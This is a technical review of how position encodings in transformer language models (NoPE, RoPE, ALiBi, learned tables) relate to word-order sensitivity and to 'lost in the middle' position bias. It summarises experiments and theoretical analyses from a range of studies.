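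Gelberg and colleagues offer an explanation for the slower learning. At the start of training, token vectors are small and nearly alike, so a NoPE model attends almost evenly to everything. Averaging similar vectors cannot make them more different, so attention stays nearly even in every layer. The gradients that would train a head to favour a particular position are therefore small. RoPE avoids this because its attention scores vary with the offset even when the tokens are identical. In untrained models, Gelberg and colleagues found that the gradients towards two common patterns, attention to the current token and to the previous one, were much smaller with NoPE, and that the gap grew in deeper layers.

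If the difficulty lies in training, a model trained with RoPE should be able to work without it afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps, then removed the encoding and trained for another 2,000. It matched a model that had used RoPE for all 16,000 steps, and it predicted text better than one that had used NoPE from the start. The two models without RoPE ended with the same architecture, so NoPE's disadvantage in this experiment came from how the model was trained, not from a limit on what such a model can represent.

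## Which tasks depend on word order, and which encodings serve them best?

Word order matters most for parsing a sentence, judging its grammar, working out what a pronoun refers to or finding an answer in a passage. It matters much less for identifying a topic or telling a positive review from a negative one. In experiments that compared encodings, relative ones did better at parsing and finding answers, but the choice of encoding made little difference to most classification tasks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from bidirectional models the size of BERT.

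### Measuring order sensitivity

Order sensitivity is the change in a model's output when its input tokens change places. Let f(x) be the output for a text x, πx the same text in another order, and D a measure of the difference between two outputs. The order sensitivity on x is the average of

D(f(x), f(πx))

over many random orders π. In the simplest version, D is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

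A model can have information about word order without using it. If a film review contains the word "thrilling", a classifier may label it positive however its words are ordered, even though the model's internal vectors encode every word's position. Low sensitivity to word order may therefore result from the encoding, from what the model learned, or from a task that doesn't require order.

The kind of shuffling also matters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, build "impossible languages" by rearranging English sentences. One version shuffles each sentence in its own random order, which destroys the order information. Another uses a fixed reordering, so a model that learned the rule could recover the original sentence.

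### Shuffling the input of a trained model

Around 2020, several groups found that BERT and its successors often gave the same answers to scrambled sentences. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on tasks from GLUE and then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, half with each label, so accuracy started at 100% and chance was 50%. Their sensitivity score is

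s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is chance.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy after shuffling (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7 | 0.99 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 75.7 | 0.49 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 83.2 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 83.9 | 0.32 |
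| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 84.0 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 89.4 | 0.21 |

A score near 1 means about half the predictions changed. On CoLA, the models classified most shuffled sentences as ungrammatical, which was still the correct label for half the examples.

Pham and colleagues argue that a model that understood language would reject shuffled sentences or perform at chance on them. That standard is too strict for film reviews, where a jumbled sentence can still reveal the writer's opinion. A better test swaps two nouns so that the sentence stays grammatical but changes meaning, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On QQP, 87% of the models' correct predictions stayed the same after such swaps. Even if every changed prediction was for a pair originally marked as duplicates, the models still marked about three quarters of such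 pairs as duplicates after the swap.

Position encodings are probably not the main cause of this insensitivity. In *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021), recurrent and convolutional networks also gave shuffled examples the same labels as the originals, although order is built into their computation. The result held in both English and Chinese. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) suggests that the cause lies in the tasks. When a language model predicted the most likely order of the shuffled words, performance on GLUE fell only slightly or not at all, so the original order added little that could not be inferred from the words. Training also matters, as *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that a different training method made BERT-based models significantly more sensitive to order.

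### Shuffling the training text

A model might need natural word order during pre-training even if it later ignores order on simple tasks. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia, with each sentence shuffled so that no word kept its place, and then fine-tuning them on normal sentences. It also trained a RoBERTa model without position embeddings on normal text.

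The model trained on shuffled text scored on average only 3.3 points below the normal one on GLUE and PAWS, a paraphrase test built from sentences with swapped words. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested the same models on harder tasks, including ReCoRD and WinoGrande, and found larger losses. In ReCoRD, the model fills in a missing name in a statement about a news article, and in WinoGrande it identifies what an ambiguous expression refers to.

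| Test | Normal text | Shuffled text | Normal text, no position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Ravishankar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." "He" is equally associated with Sid and Mark, so a model has to identify the subject of "explained", which in English depends on word order. ReCoRD and WinoGrande also exclude examples that simple word associations could solve.

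Part of the models' success on GLUE and PAWS came from fine-tuning. When Sinha, Jia and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, accuracy hardly changed on QQP and QNLI but fell considerably on PAWS, RTE and CoLA. The models had evidently learned to use word order on those three tasks from the unshuffled sentences in fine-tuning.

Position embeddings helped even a model trained on shuffled text. Ravishankar and colleagues found that the shuffling moved whole words, before the tokenizer split rare words into pieces. The pieces stayed together and in order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also stayed together by chance. Even when the pieces themselves were shuffled, small models learned slightly regular position embeddings, because sentence length is correlated with which words a sentence contains.

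Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether order information survived by training a simple classifier to decide from two words' final vectors which came first in a normal sentence. With 5,000 training examples, it was right 82% of the time for the normal model, 65% for the model trained on shuffled text and 53% for the one without position embeddings. This shows that shuffled models keep track of where each word stands in the sentence they are given, which is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that these models retain information about natural word order.

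The shuffled model had learned little about using that information, as a grammar test shows. In a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun. Sinha, Jia and colleagues asked each model, without fine-tuning, which verb form was more probable. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59% (chance was 50%).

### Thirteen versions of BERT

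The largest comparison of encodings on these older tasks is still by Wang and colleagues, who tested six basic encodings, six combinations and BERT without any encoding. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Encoding | GLUE average | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| Learned table | 82.2 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 80.5 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
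| Learned relative vectors | 81.7 | 90.5 | 79.9 |
| Fixed sinusoidal relative vectors | 81.8 | 90.3 | 78.8 |
| Relative sinusoids with learned frequencies | 82.2 | 90.5 | 79.4 |
| Learned table and learned relative vectors | 81.8 | 90.6 | 80.3 |

Removing position information lowered the average GLUE score by 5.6 points and the SQuAD 1.1 score by 53. Nearly half of the GLUE drop came from CoLA, where the score fell from 60.2 to 39.0. Without CoLA, the average drop was 3.4 points.

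SQuAD is harder without positional encodings because the model has to mark the first and last word of the answer, whereas a classifier needs only one label for the whole text. In a bidirectional model without positional encodings, every "the" in the passage has the same vector, so the model can't distinguish between them or identify which words are adjacent.

Even the GLUE loss is probably an underestimate, because Wang and colleagues started from a published BERT model that had already been trained with positions. Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained theirs without positions from the beginning. On the six tasks both studies used, apart from CoLA, the average loss was about 4 points in Wang's study and about 15 in Sinha and Jia's.

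Wang and colleagues' starting point also favoured BERT's own learned table, which makes the relative encodings' advantage on SQuAD more convincing. The relative encodings gained about 1 point on the first version of SQuAD and 2.3 to 3.4 on the second, differences that the team found statistically significant. The same starting point makes the learned table's good result on GLUE weak evidence in its favour. About 70% of its lead over fixed sinusoids on GLUE came from two tasks, CoLA and RTE.

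Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to the learned table's special treatment of [CLS], which helps only with classification. SQuAD answers can be anywhere in a passage, which favours encodings that treat equal offsets alike. This explanation is plausible, but the relative schemes also acted in every layer and changed the value vectors, so dependence on offsets may not account for the whole gain. The comparison doesn't include RoPE, ALiBi or T5's bias.

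### What twelve models can show about the three properties

Wang and colleagues also asked whether encodings that violate translation invariance, monotonicity or symmetry perform worse. They measured the violations in the first-layer attention of each of the twelve models with an encoding, then correlated them with task scores across the models. A negative correlation means models with larger violations scored lower.

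| Violation | GLUE | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, first 20 offsets | −0.21 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| Monotonicity, all offsets | 0.48 | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Translation invariance, all tokens | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Translation invariance, without special tokens | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Symmetry | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Twelve data points leave a wide margin of error. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be −0.97 to −0.70 for the correlation of −0.91, −0.88 to −0.06 for the correlation of −0.61 between translation invariance and GLUE, and −0.32 to 0.75 for the correlation between symmetry and GLUE. The last interval is compatible with symmetry hurting GLUE scores, having no effect or helping somewhat.

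The models are not independent, however, because half of them combine encodings from the other half. Nine have a relative component. The three that don't have the largest violations of local monotonicity and are among the four lowest scorers on SQuAD 1.1, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between absolute and relative encodings in general. Among the nine models with a relative component, the correlation calculated from the published scores is −0.75, but it weakens to −0.38 when one model is left out.

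The correlation between translation invariance and GLUE scores changes sign depending on whether the measurement includes special tokens. When they are included, BERT's original learned table violates translation invariance by far the most, and it also has one of the best GLUE scores. This fits the explanation about [CLS], but the table would probably have scored well anyway because of its head start. Overall, the correlations suggest that regular attention over short distances goes with better answers on SQuAD, but they can't show that the regularity causes the improvement.

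### Adding translation invariance to ALBERT

Wennberg and Henter tested the benefit more directly by adding a translation-invariant term to a trained model. Their method, translation-invariant self-attention (TISA), adds a function of the offset m = j − i to each attention score:

f(m) = Σₛ aₛ exp(−|bₛ| (m − cₛ)²)

Each term is a bell-shaped curve with a learned height aₛ, width (set by bₛ) and centre cₛ. A curve centred on −1, for example, raises the score of the previous token. Every head in every layer learns its own curves.

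With five curves per head on top of ALBERT's position table, scores rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points on seven of eight GLUE tasks. MNLI, another test of whether one text implies another, rose from 83.8 to 84.8, and CoLA from 57.2 to 58.5. These scores are medians of five runs on development data. Some of the gains may be noise, since one curve per head lowered the RTE score by 1.8 points while three or five raised it by 0.7.

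Without the position table that the model had trained with, the curves recovered only part of the drop in MNLI score. The original model scored 83.8, a model with no position information scored 78.8, and one with five curves scored 81.6. A few parameters can therefore carry useful information about offsets. The experiment doesn't show that a fully translation-invariant model would be better, because the version that improved on ALBERT kept its absolute positions.

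### Comparisons with equal training

Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2025), in *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility*, avoided the problem of inherited weights by training 21 RoBERTa-sized models from scratch. For each of seven languages, they trained one model with absolute position encoding, one with relative and one with none, all with the same settings and 100 million lines of text. The languages ranged from English, whose word order is fairly rigid, to Basque, Hungarian and Tamil, where subjects and objects can move more freely.

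The relative encoding gave the most consistent results across languages and tasks. How much an encoding mattered depended mainly on the task:

- In dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, models without an encoding did drastically worse. In Basque, accuracy was 40 points lower than with the relative encoding, despite the language's flexible order.
- In named entity recognition, the gap was smaller but the relative encoding was generally still the best.
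- In topic classification, the three versions usually scored close together.
- In choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the relative encoding was far ahead in English, Hungarian and Turkish, while the three versions scored about the same in Basque and Tamil.

Ghosh and colleagues found that position encodings matter less in languages with complex word forms, and attributed this to those languages' freer word order. Tatariya and colleagues later found no clear relationship of that kind. They point out that the earlier study removed position encodings from models already trained with them, a weakness it shares with Wang and colleagues' test without an encoding.

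Equal settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, though. The English and Hebrew models with absolute positions failed to converge in pre-training. Better settings might have helped them, and perhaps also the models without an encoding. Some of the relative encoding's advantage may therefore come from easier training, which is still useful in practice.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares RoPE and ALiBi in causal models with 259 million parameters and the same training setup. ALiBi did somewhat worse across language modelling, general-knowledge questions and SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. Both encodings improved as the training window grew to an intermediate length, then got worse as it grew further. The experiment didn't scramble any text, so it compares the encodings' general performance rather than their sensitivity to word order.

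### Scrambled text in more recent tests

Even models that ignore word order in classification can depend on it heavily when they predict words. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) scrambled sentences in five languages and tested how well two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, filled in missing words. Performance fell by 91% to 98%. Because these models are from the same generation as those in the GLUE experiments, this is further evidence that GLUE failed to detect the models' ability to use word order.

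Word order also affects the internal vectors of large language models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether two models represent the same pairs of sentences as similar. This alignment was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled words. Scrambling had almost no effect in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network. Early vectors therefore mainly reflect which words are present, while later ones depend more on their order.

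*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to the next prediction. Positions contributed in almost the same pattern for normal and scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99, in two models with learned positional encodings and two with RoPE. A model's preference for particular positions, the subject of the next section, is therefore largely separate from its use of word order.

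A task that involves scrambled text may not test order sensitivity. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to restore fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean from every possible wrong order. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models succeeded in 12% to 31% of cases. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 20% to 62%, but most models gained much less.

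The correct answer is the same for all 23 wrong orders of an expression, so a perfect solver could ignore the order of the input. The test measures whether a model can recall an expression from its characters and write it correctly, so a low score is not evidence of a poor position encoding. The twelve models date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### When order should not matter

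Sensitivity to order is a disadvantage when the order is arbitrary, as with a set of examples in a prompt. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave Qwen2.5-7B tasks in which the order of the examples carried no information. They left the text unchanged but restarted the position numbers within each example, so the numbers no longer showed which example came first. The variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, while the prediction loss rose only from 0.616 to 0.636. In a second task, where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

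Chlon and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to predict random sequences of two symbols, where only the number of each symbol matters. Reordering a sequence changed the predictions slightly in models with a learned table, sinusoids, RoPE or ALiBi, and only by rounding error in the model without an encoding. Averaged over orderings, all five versions came within about 0.002 bits per token of an ideal predictor, and even the worst ordering added less than 0.01 bits.

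They conclude that sensitivity to arbitrary order comes from the encoding, not the architecture. That holds for these small models, which gave the same output for any order when they had no encoding. But a causal mask can make a deeper model sensitive to order even without an encoding.

Sensitivity to order can also do little harm in ordinary use. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Chlon and colleagues arranged the eight examples in each of Qwen2.5-7B's prompts in 16 different orders. The probability of the right answer varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging the predictions over all 16 orders gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a single order, a difference well within the margin of error.

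## How far do position encodings cause position bias?

Position bias is a systematic preference for some positions in the input regardless of their content. Primacy bias favours the start of the input, and recency bias favours the end. Position encodings are one of several causes. ALiBi biases a model towards recent text, and RoPE can do so more weakly. But causal models favour the start of their input even without a position encoding, and training can create, strengthen or reduce either bias.

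### Lost in the middle

The best-known example is *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024). *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes its two tests. In one, a model answered a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers varied that document's position. In the other, the model had to find the value stored under a given key in a long file. Accuracy was highest when the relevant item was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U.

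*Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) lists the models, which date from 2023, as MPT-30B, LongChat-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3. MPT uses ALiBi, and LongChat, a version of LLaMA, uses RoPE, so the U-shape is not specific to one encoding. ALiBi's penalty can only favour recent text, so MPT's good results at the start of the input must have another cause.

Later tests on longer inputs often failed to reproduce the U. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the pattern depends mainly on how much of the context window the input fills. They placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked six models about the passage. The models were three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with context windows from 8,000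 to 128,000 tokens.

When the input filled up to about half the context window, accuracy followed the U-shaped curve. In longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for those at the end stayed high. Near the limit of the window, the models did better the closer the passage was to the end. All six models use RoPE, so the encoding alone does not determine where in the input a model is most accurate. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped curve is typical of short inputs because models are trained mostly on short texts.

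They also paired each reasoning question with one that only asked for a fact from the passage. When a model got the factual question right, its accuracy on the reasoning question depended much less on position. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore came from models failing to find the passage.

Some newer models show little of the effect, at least in some settings. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from Chinese developers a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long text. The table shows results for four pairs of older and newer models when the rest of the text, about 64,000 tokens, was other problems with worked solutions.

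| Developer | Older model: accuracy at the end, change in the middle | Newer model: accuracy at the end, change in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash: 96%, −88 points | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 100%, −32 points |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX: 90%, −34 points | GLM-5.1: 96%, +2 points |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2: 98%, 0 points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 100%, −4 points |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 98%, −6 points | Kimi K2.6: 94%, +2 points |

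Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. Ordinary prose, tested on the five older models, caused no measurable loss in three of them.

Much of the loss seems to come from models solving the wrong problem. Among the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the text matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. In texts of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end restored accuracy to within 4 points of its normal level. Zhang and colleagues did not test problems at the start of the text, so their results concern recency and not the whole U-shaped curve.

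The pattern can reverse depending on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks. But most models did best in the middle when filling in a missing sentence. The paper attributes this to reliance on superficial cues such as overlapping words.

### Why stacked layers favour the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu and colleagues explain primacy without referring to encodings. A token can influence a later one directly, through attention, or indirectly, through the tokens in between, and earlier tokens have more of these indirect routes.

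The three-token example with equal attention, from the section on models without an encoding, shows the effect. After one layer, a third of the last token's output comes from each token. In the second layer, the last token averages the three first-layer outputs, and the first token contributes to all three.

| Attention layers | Share from first token | Share from second token | Share from third token |
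|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

Wu and colleagues prove a general version for networks that consist only of attention layers with bounded weights. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 1 for every token in the text. The share of any later token j after t further layers is at most

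C (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. The words in the text can slow the drift towards the first token but cannot stop it.

The mask determines where influence collects. If each token can attend only to the last few tokens, influence still collects on the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If every token can attend to all of the first K tokens, including when it is one of them, influence collects on all K. These are the same positions where earlier measurements had found attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

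### How a distance penalty moves the peak

An encoding that favours nearby tokens works against this drift. Suppose every layer applies ALiBi's penalty with slope m, which multiplies the weight of a token x places back by e^(−mx). Information from that token can reach the current one in a single jump or in several smaller jumps spread over the layers. The penalties of the smaller jumps multiply to the same e^(−mx), so all routes cost the same, but a deeper network has more of them. With t layers after the first, there are "t + x choose x" ways to divide x places among the layers. The token's share of influence is therefore roughly proportional to

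(t + x choose x) · e^(−mx)

Moving one place further back multiplies the number of routes by (t + x + 1)/(x + 1) and the penalty factor by e^(−m). The share keeps growing as long as the product of these two is above 1, so it peaks at about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 1, the peak is 5.8 tokens back for t = 10 and 17.5 tokens back for t = 30. But in a single layer with equal content scores, the current token always has the largest share.

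ALiBi's usual slopes are gentler. For t = 30, a slope of 1/2 puts the peak 46 tokens back, and a slope of 1/256 puts it about 7,700 tokens back. If the text is shorter than that distance, the first token has the largest share. These are extreme cases, because a real ALiBi model uses all its slopes in every layer, but they show how a model can be biased towards the start of a text even though every layer penalises distance.

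For RoPE, Wu and colleagues combine the same count of routes with the bell-shaped decay they prove for a single slow pair of dimensions. The peak again moves back with more layers and forward with faster rotation. Because the decay is so gradual, RoPE counteracts the drift much less than ALiBi does. Both formulas hold only up to constant factors that depend on the depth and the words, so they predict trends but not the peak's exact location in a trained model.

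### Experiments with and without a mask

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks with one head per layer. Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and ended with another item whose label the network had to predict. The test items came from classes that were not in the training data, so the network had to find the right label in the input.

In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position during training, so the data introduced no position bias. To measure the network's own bias, the researchers put identical items at two positions and treated the label at one as correct, then the label at the other. Deeper networks were more biased toward earlier positions, whichever encoding they used. ALiBi's penalty and RoPE both reduced this bias and increased attention to recent items, and ALiBi's effect was considerably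 larger. These results agree with the theory.

In the second experiment, the matching item was always first or last, with equal probability. Two-layer networks then learned the following preferences:

| Mask | No encoding | Sinusoidal vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither end | Both ends | Both ends |
| Causal | Start only | Both ends | Both ends |

With only a causal mask, the network could learn to favour the start but not the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Kazemnejad and colleagues' suggestion, a causal mask does not imitate a position encoding, because a network with a real encoding could have learned to favour either end. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction requires a start token and a feed-forward network. Wu and colleagues' inputs had no start token, and their network had no feed-forward networks between its attention layers. The experiment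 therefore leaves open whether a full transformer without a position encoding could learn to favour the end.

The networks with an encoding also reproduced the U-shape, with accuracy slightly higher at the start than at the end, but only when the training data favoured both ends. The U did not appear with unbiased data or with the other biases the researchers tried. In this experiment, the encoding let the network learn a bias from the data but did not create the bias itself.

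### A U-shape before training

Deep models do not rely almost entirely on the first token, although attention-only theory predicts that they should. The theory omits residual connections. Suppose each layer in the three-token example keeps half of a token's vector and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the first, middle and last tokens contribute 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 of the last token's vector, so the middle token now contributes least.

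Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works this out for untrained networks of any depth. Before training, attention is almost equal, as in the example. Let α be the weight of attention in each of H layers and 1 − α the weight of the residual connection. In a long text, the influence on the final vector of a token at a fraction x of the way through is

ρ(x) = Σᵣ (H choose r) αʳ (1 − α)^(H − r) · (ln 1/x)^(r − 1) / (r − 1)!

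The sum runs from r = 1 to H, where r is the number of layers in which information travels through attention instead of the residual connection. The last token has an additional share of (1 − α)^H from the path that takes the residual connection in every layer.

For example, with 24 layers and α = 0.1, a token 1% of the way through the text has 7.4 times an even share of influence, a token halfway through has 0.46 times, and a token 90% of the way through has 0.24 times. The last token also has an extra 8% of the total influence, which is about 160 times an even share in a text of 2,048 tokens.

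This U is unusual because its lowest point is the second-last token rather than the middle. Influence falls from the first token to that point, then jumps at the last token. The formula therefore explains why the last token matters, but not why models retrieve a passage more easily when it is near the end. Chowdhury observes that a trained model spreads the peak over the final 10% to 15% of the text, so this wider recency effect develops during training.

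Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how strongly the final vector responded to small changes in each input token. The formula's ranking of the positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured ranking. Removing RoPE from the model hardly changed the measured ranking, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This follows from the argument about random vectors in the section on distance, which implies that RoPE cannot favour any distance before training.

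The U was deeper after training, with the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000. The trained model also had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, which the untrained one lacked. In a separate run of 100 training steps from random weights, the middle had less influence than the ends throughout.

These results show that a U-shaped influence profile can arise without a position encoding. They provide less evidence about what encodings do in trained models. RoPE has no effect on random queries and keys, but it can affect those produced by training, and Chowdhury did not compare fully trained models with and without it. The tenfold increase in the ratio could come from the encoding, the data or both. The evidence therefore does not fully support Chowdhury's conclusion that changes to RoPE merely treat a symptom.

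### Three forces in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, apply a similar analysis to trained models. They describe how layer t passes information between tokens with the matrix

R⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1 − λₜ) I + λₜ A⁽ᵗ⁾

A⁽ᵗ⁾ contains the attention weights, I stands for the residual connection, and λₜ is the relative strength of attention in that layer. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each input token's influence on the final position. Under a mild condition on the attention weights, which holds almost exactly in the models they checked, they prove that three forces act on this influence:

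- The causal mask moves it towards the start with every added layer.
- Stronger residual connections, meaning a smaller λₜ, move it towards the end.
- An encoding that favours recent tokens, such as ALiBi, also moves it towards the end.

The proofs give the direction of each force but not its size. In the models tested, the combination usually produced a U.

A very deep network would still collapse onto the first token if the sum of all the λₜ grows without limit as layers are added, but not if the sum stays finite. In the three-token example with λₜ fixed at 1/2, the first token's share reaches 90% after ten layers, so a residual connection alone only delays the collapse. If λₜ instead starts at 1/2 and halves with every layer, the last token keeps more than 46% of the influence on its own final vector, however many layers follow. The theorem concerns infinitely deep networks, and Herasimchyk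 and colleagues do not claim that real models meet either condition.

To test the theory, they estimated λₜ from the sizes of the vectors in each layer:

λₜ = (size after attention + size of attention's update − size before) / (2 × size after attention)

If the sizes are 11, 2 and 10, λₜ is 3/22, or 0.14. They then predicted the influence profiles of ten trained models, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE, and compared these predictions with profiles measured from gradients. Their error measure is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one.

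Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average error was 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' attention-only theory, 0.60 with λₜ fixed at 1/2, and 0.09 with the measured values of λₜ, which gave the lowest error in every combination. The researchers also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

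The ALiBi results are the most informative because the researchers could set all content scores to zero. The prediction then used only the mask, the fixed slopes and the measured λₜ, and its error was still between 0.02 and 0.15 on the main dataset. For RoPE, removing the content would also remove the position signal, so the researchers averaged the trained model's attention patterns, adjusted for the values, over many texts. The good fit for RoPE therefore doesn't show how much is due to the encoding and how much to what the model has learned. Chowdhury also objects that the λₜ for both groups come from trained models, so the predicted shape may partly reflect training.

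Normalization, which rescales each token's vector between steps, may be another cause. Junu Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a common form, LayerNorm, in a simplified mathematical model. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues' summary, LayerNorm makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens, even with residual connections. The result covers only the scores in that layer, not influence through the whole network. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that their ALiBi predictions are accurate without a term for normalization, though their measured λₜ may already include some of its effect.

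### Influence and retrieval accuracy

A U-shaped influence profile does not by itself explain the accuracy drop that Liu and colleagues found. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that connection to future work. Chowdhury calls the "lost in the middle" effect structurally inevitable in deep causal transformers, but also says the influence measure does not directly capture retrieval accuracy. Both studies measure how much a small change in each token affects the output, usually averaged over many texts. In ordinary text, the next word often depends mostly on the last few words, so a model that predicts well should give the middle little influence on average. The same model may still find a fact in the middle when asked about it. Several of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested did so in some settings, although they have causal masks and residual connections like the older ones.

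Different measures of influence can also seem to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues found that greater depth favours the start of the sequence. Rahimi and colleagues, however, studied next-word prediction in windows of ten words and found that recency bias grows from layer to layer. In early layers, the last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the contribution to the prediction, and in the final layer the last position accounted for nearly all of it.

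Wu and colleagues trace the final vector back to the input tokens, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measure which positions carry the relevant information at each layer. The model predicts the next word from the last position's vector, so any information it uses must reach that position by the final layer, wherever it came from.

Rahimi and colleagues compared models with different encodings. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo use learned position tables, while Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B use RoPE, yet recency bias grew with depth in all four. The first positions contributed most in the early layers of GPT-Neo and Llama 3, and little in Phi-2, so primacy bias did not correspond to the type of encoding either.

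### What training requires

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that position bias is an adaptation to the tasks a model learns. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, all from random weights, on lists of 64 words. In one task, adapted from psychology, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In another, it had to repeat only the last one to seven words.

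Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those trained to recall the last few words were most accurate on the most recent ones. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy on the whole list was U-shaped, higher for words at the beginning and end than for those in the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly every word when trained on both tasks, but it started from either the beginning or the end.

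Recency matches what the second task rewards. Primacy needs more explanation, because the first task treats all words equally. A recurrent network also showed primacy, but T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, started recalling from any position about equally often. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that primacy requires both a demand to remember the whole list and processing from left to right. When they disrupted the attention sinks in the trained models, primacy disappeared and recall of the whole list got worse, but recall of the last few words did not change.

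Encodings play a small role in this account, since the same preferences developed with GPT-2's learned position embeddings and Llama's RoPE, and primacy also developed in a recurrent network without attention. But the evidence for primacy is weaker than the term suggests, because the models trained only on whole lists recalled almost everything. Their primacy was mainly a preference about where to start rather than a difference in accuracy. T5 also differs from the other models in other ways besides its mask.

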